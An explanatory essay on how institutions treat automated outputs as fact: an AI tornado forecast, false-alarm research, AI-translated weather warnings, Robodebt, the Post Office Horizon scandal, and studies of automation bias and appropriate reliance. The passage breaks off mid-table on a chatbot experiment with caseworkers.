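In May 2024 an AI model called Nadocast forecast a roughly 3% to 5% chance of tornadoes southwest of Pittsburgh two days later. Matthew Kramar, the science and operations officer at the local National Weather Service office, told Morrison, a reporter for Pittsburgh's Public Source, that this was hundreds of times the average chance. The probability seemed to rise as the day approached, but Kramar and the other forecasters saw nothing worrying in the underlying weather data and concluded the model was wrong. Three tornadoes struck on 11 May. A week later the model again showed a small chance, and six tornadoes struck. Kramar now thinks the office should probably have issued some kind of alert.

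Since then, Kramar has looked at the AI model's map after finishing each analysis. If the two agree, Kramar feels more confident, and if they don't, Kramar tries to work out why. Because Kramar looks at the map last, the model cannot influence the initial analysis. When similar conditions returned on 29 April 2026, the forecasters were prepared.

Two outbreaks are not enough to show that Nadocast's probabilities are calibrated, especially as people tend to remember the few such forecasts that come true. The forecasters' new habit is reasonable even before anyone has checked the model's full record, because looking at a map takes almost no effort. Putting extra staff on shift is reasonable for the same reason. A 3% chance two days ahead can justify both without justifying a public warning.

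Cancelling a stadium concert is expensive. On 6 June 2026 the country singer Morgan Wallen called off a show at Pittsburgh's Acrisure Stadium because of the threat of severe weather. Six tornadoes touched down that day, all south of the city, and were gone hours before the concert was due to begin. Ticket holders could fairly have called the cancellation a false alarm, though the danger to the region was real. The decision wasn't necessarily wrong, because the organisers had to weigh both the probability they had at the time and the harm a tornado could do to a crowd in the open.

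AI models were of limited help when such a decision had to be made. A model that Ryan Sobash of the National Center for Atmospheric Research helped develop had indicated storms near Pittsburgh a week ahead, but not precisely enough for a single venue. Another, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, can pick out likely tornadoes on radar 15 minutes in advance, which is too late to empty a stadium comfortably. Aaron Hill of the University of Oklahoma told Morrison that there is no great AI model yet for tornadoes in the hours in between, because few models have enough local detail.

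### Do false alarms teach people to ignore warnings?

About 80% of tornado warnings are false alarms for the people who receive them, according to Paul Markowski, a tornado specialist at Penn State whom Morrison interviewed. Many forecasters fear that the public will respond like the villagers in the fable. Their argument has four premises:

1. A lower warning threshold produces more false alarms.
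2. People notice that more of their warnings are false.
3. They therefore trust warnings less and act on fewer of them.
4. The harm from ignored warnings outweighs the benefit of detecting more events.

If all four premises hold, forecasters should warn less often than the cost-loss rule recommends. The premise about thresholds is simple arithmetic, but the other three are claims about people and need evidence.

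Roulston and Smith found that if a fixed share of people ignore every warning, the best threshold is still C/L, because the costs and benefits of warning shrink in proportion. The best threshold changes only if people comply less when more warnings are false. In their simplest case, all forecast probabilities are equally common and the share of people who comply equals the threshold t, so a 10% threshold gets 10% compliance. A share 1 − t² of events then happens on days with a warning. If precautions cost almost nothing, the warnings prevent a fraction t × (1 − t²) of all losses. This fraction is about 10% at a threshold of 10%, and it peaks at 38% at a threshold of about 58%.

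At the time, the UK's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, far higher than the cost-loss rule alone would suggest for severe weather. But Roulston and Smith chose their compliance rates for convenience and say that the true relationship is poorly understood. In a more realistic version of their model, with rare events and people who were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced costs by less than 5%.

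The best-known evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and controlled for other influences. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. The study measured casualties, the most important outcome, but could not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

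Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 residents by telephone within weeks of 17 warnings or tornadoes and asked what they had done. They estimated that where a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of residents taking any protective action were about 18% lower. However, the response rate was only 11%. The 17 events also covered few counties, so some other difference between those counties could have produced the result.

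The same interviews cast doubt on the idea that people keep track of false alarms. In most of the areas, official records classed more than half of the warnings as false, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. The actual share of false alarms in an area did not predict the share that residents believed to be false, and that belief did not predict what they did.

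This may be partly because people mean different things by "false alarm". About 41% of respondents described it as a forecast event that did not happen as predicted, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described it as a warning issued without good reason, and some of them thought forecasters were lying. People in the second group may not count a near miss as a false alarm.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) also supports the argument. In a large regional survey, people who thought the warning system inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Comparing the answers with official records showed that the system's actual errors partly explained how accurate people thought it was. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's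 opinion of the service, so a higher threshold for issuing warnings could damage trust too.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found almost the reverse. They surveyed about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states. On average, respondents estimated their area's false alarm ratio at 39%, but the actual ratio was about 87%, and the two were uncorrelated. The actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely both respond to them and notice the false ones. When a warning proved false, people mostly felt relief and gratitude, and reported no more anger than during the warning itself.

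These results are less decisive than they look, partly because they rely on people's memories of what they did. A typical county had received only 12 or 13 tornado warnings, so its false-alarm ratio is imprecise. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false, and with many ratios at or near 100%, a real effect would be hard to detect.

An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn avoids some of these problems because the researchers controlled the false alarms. Participants decided whether to salt roads against ice, with advice from a decision aid. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, they were less likely to follow the advice when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms (68%) than when 29 of 45 were (64%). The effect was moderate, and Lim and colleagues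 note that lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. However, Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that stating a probability made people more likely to trust a warning and comply with it.

False alarms seem to reduce compliance somewhat, at least in some settings, but probably not because people keep track of what share of warnings are false. This effect is a weak reason to warn less often. Simmons and Sutter, who found the largest effect, also found that longer notice saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more events, or by missing more events to avoid false alarms.

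Evacuations may be different, because leaving home ahead of a hurricane or wildfire can take days and a good deal of money, whereas sheltering from a tornado usually takes minutes. *Behavioral Fatigue* cites many reports of people who died because they stayed put after several false alarms, and suggests that some of them may have been genuinely exhausted. More recently, Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) summarised research from several disciplines, which found that false alarms generally do not make people less likely to respond, provided they understand the basis for the warning.

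### Receiving, understanding and believing a warning

Before people act on a warning, they must receive it, understand it, believe it and decide that the danger applies to them. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* describes these stages and notes that phone alerts can fail at the first one, because children may have no phone and older people may not know how to use the technology.

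Wording affects whether people understand what to do. Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, who studies weather communication at the University of Illinois, told NPR Illinois in *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026) that a warning should come from a reliable source and give clear start and end times, a specific location, the hazard and its risks. Many messages interrupt people without telling them what to do, and Trujillo-Falcón thinks this is why the public is tired of them. Labels can also mislead. In August 2026 a thunderstorm in Bloomington-Normal, Illinois, knocked down far more trees than the tornadoes in April, and residents could hardly believe a thunderstorm had done it. The Weather Service can now add a tag such as "considerable" or "catastrophic" to show how much damage it expects.

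The surveys suggest that doubts about accuracy are only a small part of why people don't act on warnings. When Lim and colleagues asked people why they had not acted on a tornado warning, 33% said they had not believed the storm was a threat and 21% said past experience had told them they were safe. Only 11% said they had doubted the alert, and about as many said that nobody else was doing anything. In the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, households without an emergency plan had less than half the odds of taking protective action than households with one. Their model associates a false alarm ratio 38 points higher with roughly the same difference. Cautious people may be more likely both to make plans and to take shelter, so the plan itself may not explain the whole difference.

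Many people look to others for confirmation before they act, and this can mislead them. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* describes experiments in which groups of players had to decide whether to pay $1 to evacuate from a possible disaster. One member of the group could know whether the danger was real. Talking to each other reduced needless evacuations, but it also reduced necessary ones, because false reassurance often spread further than true warnings. In groups of 20 facing a real disaster, players ended up with an average of $0.47, when they could have kept $2.90 if everyone had left. Real disasters involve much higher stakes and visible signs of danger, so the size of the loss may not carry over to them. The experiments still suggest why an official warning can fail even when somebody in the neighbourhood knows it is true.

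### Warnings translated by AI

About 26 million people in the United States have a limited ability to read, speak, write or understand English, according to census figures in Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). Even a well-worded English warning may be useless to them. The Weather Service began using AI to translate some of its forecasts and warnings in 2021, and now translates into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. Forecasters write the English text and a language model translates it in near real time. According to the National Weather Service, professional translators and bilingual forecasters trained the models, and automation saves the forecasters time.

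Speed is the main argument for using AI to translate warnings, because a tornado warning may give people only a few minutes. A reader who knows no English relies on both the forecaster's warning and the model's translation, and cannot check the translation against the original, so a mistranslated place name or instruction could send them the wrong way. Yoksoulian (2026) reports on a published study of how the service developed the programme. Trujillo-Falcón and Monica Bozeman, a scientist at the Weather Service, led the study, so it is informed but not independent.

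The programme has also been fragile. In 2025 the service stopped the translations. An employee told Grist, in *If You Don't Speak English, You Will No Longer Be Warned*, that the AI had translated hundreds of thousands of alerts and that people who did not understand English were now significantly less safe. An internal memo showed that the service did not plan to return to its previous method of producing Spanish radio broadcasts in the southern region, home to 77 million people. Automation had replaced that method, so nothing took over when the automated translations stopped. The service later agreed to resume them, according to the Associated Press' *National Weather Service to resume translating its products for non-English speakers*.

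In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the translations were still not available nationwide. The National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of local forecast offices were taking part in the project. Emergency alerts to mobile phones go out in English and Spanish, but alerts on television and radio are usually only in English. The service had no plan setting out the project's goals and the resources it needed, and GAO (2026) recommended that it write one.

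Wider coverage would not show that the translations work. Comparing them with a professional's version can test their accuracy, but to find out whether they lead people to take shelter, someone has to ask the people who received them. The Weather Service has not done enough of this even in English. Bewley and colleagues found that its parent agency does not assess how well its tornado warnings communicate risk, and recommended that it study how the warnings affect what people do.

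## How an unchecked output comes to be treated as fact

A system's output can come to be treated as fact without anyone checking it. This usually begins when an agency lets the output take effect unless somebody objects. That shifts the burden of proof from the agency to the person affected, who must now show, for example, that they don't owe money. A lack of reply seems to confirm the output, and staff tend to attribute complaints to individual mistakes. Meanwhile the agency comes to need the system to be right, because it has promised savings or punished people based on the output.

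Unchecked outputs were treated as fact in both Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon accounts. Robodebt applied a fixed rule and Horizon was ordinary accounting software with faults in it, so neither involved machine learning.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to look for benefit overpayments going back to 2010. People on benefits reported their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the department's benefits service. The tax office separately held a record of what employers had paid each person over the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the body that investigates corruption in the federal government, describes how the department combined the two:

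1. It took a person's pay for the whole tax year from the tax office's records.
2. It divided that pay evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the averaged figure was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they did not prove it, it recalculated the benefit from the averaged figure and demanded the difference.

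Consider someone who spends half the year on benefits with no earnings, then finds a job and earns A$13,000 in the other half.

| | Actual pay per fortnight | Averaged pay per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$500 |
| 13 fortnights in work | A$1,000 | A$500 |

This person correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits. Averaging assigns them A$500 of income for each of those fortnights, or A$6,500 in all. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The department would conclude it had overpaid by A$200 a fortnight and demand A$2,600 from someone who owed nothing.

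In this example, the tax office's annual figure and the recipient's fortnightly figures are both accurate. Averaging creates a false discrepancy by moving pay from months when the person was claiming nothing into months when they were claiming. It can also make someone's income on benefits look too low, but the department sent no letter in those cases because it acted only when the averaged figure was higher than the reported one.

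The department often spread pay over the period of employment that the employer had given, rather than over a full year, according to extracts from the official inquiry's report republished by Self-Employed Australia. Accurate dates would have spared the person in the example but would not have helped a casual worker whose shifts varied from week to week.

### Why the debts were unlawful

Australian law bases each fortnight's benefit on what the person actually earned in that fortnight, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains. An annual total cannot show fortnightly earnings unless the pay was steady. The department averaged the annual total across fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings, when it was only a reason to ask about them.

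Before 2015, Centrelink averaged incomes relatively seldom, according to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers. Its staff helped recipients by using their legal powers to obtain payslips or bank statements. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find these themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), the report of a disciplinary inquiry into the officials involved, found that the department applied the averaged figure automatically if recipients could not disprove it, even when they had never received the department's letter.

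The government was entitled to recover real overpayments, and some recipients had certainly under-reported their earnings. But defending the scheme on the grounds that everyone had a chance to respond, and that an honest person with payslips had little to fear, means treating silence as evidence of a debt. People also stay silent because they have moved house, because their former employer has closed, or because they don't understand the letter. HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries had the same weakness when it ended payments to parents who did not write back. In Australia the weakness was also a legal defect, because a missing reply did not show what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight.

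Payslips did not always resolve a disputed debt either. One casual worker told a Senate committee that Centrelink had advised them to guess their earnings when they did not yet know what they would be paid. They later received a large debt, and sending in some payslips made no difference. The system treated the mismatch that resulted from Centrelink's advice as the worker's failure to report.

### The warnings

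The department knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014 the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services sent its proposal to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, later prime minister. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that Human Services had recognised in the proposal that averaging would probably misstate fortnightly income and would require new legislation. The proposal also linked averaging to 866,857 reviews of recipients and savings of about A$1 billion.

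A Cabinet committee approved the scheme that March. The proposal it considered did not mention the averaging or the legal obstacle. From then on the government's budget included the savings, and anyone who wanted to stop averaging would presumably have had to explain where the money would come from.

By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, and the press was reporting debts that made no sense. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. After the inquiry began, the Department of Social Services obtained a second legal opinion, this time favourable to the scheme. The Royal Commission later found that this opinion was wrong and that the lawyer who gave it had been under pressure. The department sent the Ombudsman both opinions and falsely said that the earlier one concerned a different proposal.

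In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. This was worse than having no outside check, because an official with doubts could no longer point out that nobody independent had examined averaging.

The head of the Department of Human Services raised the question of lawfulness again in 2018. The Solicitor-General, who advises the government on the law, did not conclude until September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. That November, about five years after the first legal advice, the Federal Court declared in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government consented to the order, so it never had to defend the method before a judge.

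Officials inside the agencies also had doubts. Several told the disciplinary inquiry that their workplaces were hostile to criticism, which managers saw as delaying the government's policy. The agencies therefore discounted objections from their own staff as well as from recipients.

### Repayments and personal consequences

Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), or about A$2,000 each on average. It later refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts.

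Refunds did not compensate people for the years they went without the money. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this as interest for some recipients and says legal costs came out of the same sum. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence the claimants had lacked when they settled, and their lawyers appealed. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

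About 125,000 people had registered for a share of the settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average share is about A$3,800. Those who accept a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* indicates that payments to those who want an individual assessment will not start until mid-2028. The scheme's designers expected it to save about A$1 billion, but SBS News puts its total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

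Money cannot repair some of the harm. People went without food to pay the alleged debts, and some died by suicide. The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a phrase the prime minister quoted on the day it reported (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

Few officials suffered serious consequences. The disciplinary inquiry examined 16 current and former public servants and found that 12 of them had broken the civil service code of conduct a total of 97 times. Only four still worked for the government when it imposed sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. The law does not allow sanctions against former officials, but for five years they must disclose the finding if asked when they apply for government work. Two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had already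 left. They accounted for 25 of the breaches, according to the welfare charity federation ACOSS. The inquiry said it might well have recommended dismissal in several cases if the person had still been employed.

The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The official who oversees that commission found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an outside reviewer then decided the investigation should go ahead. The investigation ended in March 2026 with findings of serious corrupt conduct against two former officials. The commission found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being written, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. SBS News'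 *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed the departments for Morrison's failure to realise the advice was misleading.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The commission decides on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the law bars prosecutors from using key admissions that witnesses made to the commission. The commission made no new recommendations, because the government had already adopted the Royal Commission's reforms to budget proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman.

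Of the 97 breaches of the code in Robodebt, 17 concerned honesty or misleading information, 42 a lack of care and diligence, and 38 a failure to uphold the service's values and reputation. Most of the misconduct was therefore of a kind that busy people can commit without lying. The two findings of corruption both involved deception at a point where somebody outside the Department of Human Services could have tested the method. Inattention kept the scheme running from day to day, but an honest answer at either point might have ended it.

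### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office is a state-owned company, and self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon kept a running total of the cash and stock that a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt.

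A shortfall can have several causes. Suppose a customer pays in £500 and a software fault records the deposit twice. Horizon will show that the till should hold £1,000, so the subpostmaster will appear to be £500 short. A theft of £500 would produce the same shortfall on the screen. Distinguishing the two required the underlying transaction data, much of which Fujitsu held.

Subpostmasters who called the helpline often recalled hearing that nobody else was having trouble. That made a fault in a shared system look like hundreds of separate cases of carelessness or theft. Some paid the apparent shortfalls from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew to be wrong so that they could open the next day, and doing so exposed them to a charge of false accounting. A guilty plea to that charge looked like further evidence that Horizon was reliable, even though the defendant may have admitted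 only to covering up a shortfall that did not exist.

The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so the organisation that wanted the money back also investigated the loss and decided whether to prosecute. Courts convicted about 1,000 people over some 16 years. Only 50 to 60 of those prosecuted escaped conviction, and 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Thousands more lost their contracts or were suspended.

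Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, found that Fujitsu employees knew the original system had bugs. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports his finding that a number of senior people at the Post Office also knew it could make errors, and that some employees knew of defects in the version that replaced it in 2010. The Post Office and Fujitsu nevertheless maintained that the data were accurate. Each conviction made it harder to admit a fault, because doing so would have given earlier defendants grounds to appeal.

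The subpostmasters succeeded after 555 of them sued together, because as a group they could show a pattern rather than a single unexplained loss, and could pay for experts to examine the system. In December 2019 the Post Office agreed to pay them £58 million, most of which went on legal costs. Days later the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, that the original version was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.

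Even then, overturning the convictions took years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 in April 2021, but many other people would not or could not appeal. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed whole categories of Horizon convictions without examining each one. Some of the people it exonerated may have stolen money, but the government accepted that risk because there was no longer a practical way to separate them from the innocent.

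The Act had cleared 611 convictions by early 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). Another 174 people had not answered Ministry of Justice letters asking about their convictions. A lawyer for some victims suggested that trauma and mistrust left many unable to deal with official letters. If a scheme to correct an injustice relies on the injured person to reply, it can therefore repeat one of the causes of that injustice.

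By 31 January 2026 the three main redress schemes had paid out about £1.44 billion, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Offers of a fixed sum took 143 days on average, against a target of 30, and individually assessed claims took 450. Fujitsu has accepted that it has a moral obligation to contribute, but as of that report it had paid nothing.

Williams published the inquiry's first volume in July 2025. It covered redress and the human cost, and found a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides. Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025) noted that a more substantial report was still to come. The government tracks its response to the recommendations on a public dashboard, last updated on 13 October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026).

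No criminal trial of those responsible is near. In May 2026 police had interviewed 13 of their 53 people of interest under caution and hoped to send files to prosecutors in early 2028. They warned that the files could be delayed by up to five years unless the number of investigators doubled, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

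The full extent of the damage is also uncertain. With the Post Office's help, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes delays in reviewing those cases. Campaigners have also found evidence of faults in Capture, an accounting system that some branches used before Horizon.

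### The presumption that computers work correctly

The law of evidence favoured the Post Office because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out this rule, which the ministry also put more bluntly as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

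The rule used to be the reverse. Under a 1984 Act, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the machine had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal, and Parliament agreed in 1999. The case for the presumption runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers in everyday use are nearly always right.
2. When one goes wrong, the fault is usually obvious, or the defendant can point to some sign of it.
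3. Making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer worked would be expensive and would let guilty people escape on technicalities.
4. Courts should therefore presume that computers work and leave it to the defence to raise a doubt.

Computers are nearly always right, but they can still be wrong in many of the cases that prosecutors see. Suppose that branches submit 100,000 sets of accounts, that software faults create a false shortfall in 100 of them, and that theft or human error creates a real one in another 100. The software is right 99.9% of the time, yet half of the 200 shortfalls are false, and prosecutors look only at the shortfalls. Most tornado warnings are false alarms for the same reason, even when the forecasting system rarely errs. A court needs to know how often the computer is right when it reports a shortfall, which can't be determined from its overall accuracy alone.

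Horizon also shows that software faults can go unnoticed, since a double entry that leaves a branch £500 short looks like an ordinary shortfall. The presumption that the software worked is rebuttable. The Expert Witness Institute explains that once a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it has to prove that it worked. This is a low threshold in principle, but the error logs needed to meet it belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Defendants could not justify a demand for the logs without evidence of a fault, which they needed the logs to find.

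The argument about cost is stronger. Prosecutors depend on computers for evidence such as telephone records, bank statements and breath tests, and almost all of it is sound. A defendant with no real defence could demand proof that every device worked and hope the prosecution would run out of time or money. EMM Legal's *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’* suggests that reform could be one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' obligations in a generation.

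But the old rule's drawbacks do not justify the present one, since there are options in between. A court could require prosecutors to disclose a system's known faults and error logs at the start, and to prove its reliability only if those records gave some reason for doubt. This would take little effort for a breath-testing device with a clean record, and it might have changed the outcome of the Horizon prosecutions if the people who held the records had disclosed them honestly.

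That proviso also counts against simply restoring the 1984 rule, under which the evidence that a computer had worked properly would often come from whoever ran it. Fujitsu supplied witnesses who vouched for Horizon in court, and it would probably have supplied certificates too. Moving the burden of proof helps only if the party who carries it must produce evidence that others can test.

The ministry opened a call for evidence on the presumption on 21 January 2025. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025), from a society for technology lawyers, links the decision directly to the Horizon convictions. One of the submissions, Mason's *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), gives the closing date as 15 April. In September 2026 the ministry still listed the call as a closed call for evidence.

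The ministry wants any change to cover evidence that software generates, including by AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. This would exclude most photographs and text messages. The distinction is harder to apply to accounting systems such as Horizon, which recorded each sale and then calculated what the till should contain. A fault in the recording could make a correct calculation give the wrong answer, and a reform that covered only the calculation would not cover that fault.

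### What would change with machine learning

The type of software had little to do with how both institutions came to treat outputs as facts. Officials can treat any system's output as correct by default, and can make people disprove a neural network's score as easily as an average. The Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which a risk-scoring model helped to select parents for investigation, shows that machine learning offers no protection against this.

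Robodebt also shows that a rule's simplicity does little to get its faults corrected. Finding the fault required no more maths than dividing by 26, and several people found it. The scheme still ran for more than four years because those who understood the problem lacked the power to stop it or had reasons to keep quiet.

The legal objection would also apply to a more sophisticated system. A statistical model that took account of a person's occupation, employer and the time of year could estimate fortnightly pay much more accurately than averaging did, but its estimate would still not be what the person had earned, so it could not establish a debt by itself. The people it got wrong might even be worse off. Robodebt's errors were so common and so alike that victims could recognise each other's stories. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes, scattered among unrelated people, would produce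 fewer complaints, and officials could dismiss each one more easily.

An error by a neural network would often be harder to prove. Every averaged debt had the same flaw, so one legal argument defeated them all. Horizon's bugs were more varied, but experts could trace a particular fault through the records and show what it had done to a branch's accounts. A neural network's error often leaves no such trail. A model that is right 95% of the time is working as designed even when it is wrong, so a defendant could search for a malfunction and find none.

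The presumption concerns whether the computer was operating correctly, which hardly matters for such systems. Probable Futures, an academic research project on AI in criminal justice, argued in its submission to the ministry that the 1984 rule and the presumption are both outdated, because police and courts now use models whose outputs are probabilities. Asking whether the computer was operating correctly made some sense for a cash register, but to assess a facial recognition match, a court would need to know how often the system is wrong about people like the defendant, in images like the one in evidence, and somebody would have to have measured that error rate.

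## When officials rely too much or too little

Robodebt's averages and Horizon's shortfalls took effect unless somebody could disprove them. In many other services, the output is only advice, and an official who sees a score or a suggested answer may decide differently. Agencies often count on officials to catch a system's mistakes, which works only if they override wrong outputs and leave most of the right ones alone.

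### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two forms of it. In an omission error, an official fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a child welfare worker dismisses a worrying call because the family's risk score is low. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as sending an investigator to a family with a high score when the file shows nothing wrong.

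Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the best-known experiments on it in 2015. In one task, participants used admissions data to predict how well MBA students would do, then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's predictions or a person's. Those who had seen the model's predictions, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

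Aversion to automated systems can be as deadly as bias towards them. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it does not. An official who does this may follow advice about as often as other officials do and still treat one group worse than another.

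Whether an official has shown one of these failings depends on the other evidence they had, or could have obtained with reasonable effort, and a bad outcome alone does not settle it. If advice is right in 80 cases out of 100 and an official has nothing else to go on, following it every time is sensible and will still produce 20 mistakes. An official who ignores a payslip on the desk that contradicts the system is showing automation bias. If finding the payslip would have taken a week that nobody had, the fault lies more with the agency's staffing. Rejecting advice can also be reasonable. The Pittsburgh forecasters who set aside an AI tornado model had first checked the weather data for signs of danger and found none.

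### Measuring appropriate reliance

The share of advice that officials follow is easy to record, but it doesn't show whether they follow the right advice. Suppose a system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80.

| Official | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows 95% of all advice | 76 | 1 | 77 |
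| Follows 90% of right advice and half of wrong advice | 72 | 10 | 82 |

The official who gets 82 cases right happens to follow 82% of the advice. A colleague who followed the same share but chose at random which cases to override would get only about 69 right.

Let p be the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice that the official follows, and b the share of wrong advice that the official overrides. Then

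share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Always following the advice scores p. The official does better than that only when

b / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p)

The more accurate the advice, the better an official must be at telling right advice from wrong to improve on it. When the advice is 80% accurate, the official must override wrong advice at more than 4 times the rate of right advice. An official who overrides half of the wrong advice and a tenth of the right advice has a ratio of 5, and gets 82 cases in 100 right. When the advice is 95% accurate, the ratio must exceed 19.

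The formula counts all mistakes equally, although wrongly refusing someone food aid may do far more harm than wrongly paying it. It also leaves out what the official would have decided alone. To find that out, researchers either give one group no advice or record each person's answer before and after the advice. People rely on advice too much when they abandon a right answer for wrong advice, and too little when they keep a wrong answer despite right advice.

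In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a target in an imaginary military scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 comparable members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test earlier. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and its limits, which may explain the difference. But cadets also differ from the public in other ways, and the test involved no real targets.

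### Caseworkers and a chatbot of known quality

SNAP, the American food stamp programme, has such complicated rules that applicants often turn to caseworkers at charities for help. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 of these caseworkers in Los Angeles answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be right, so they could vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

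| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57% |
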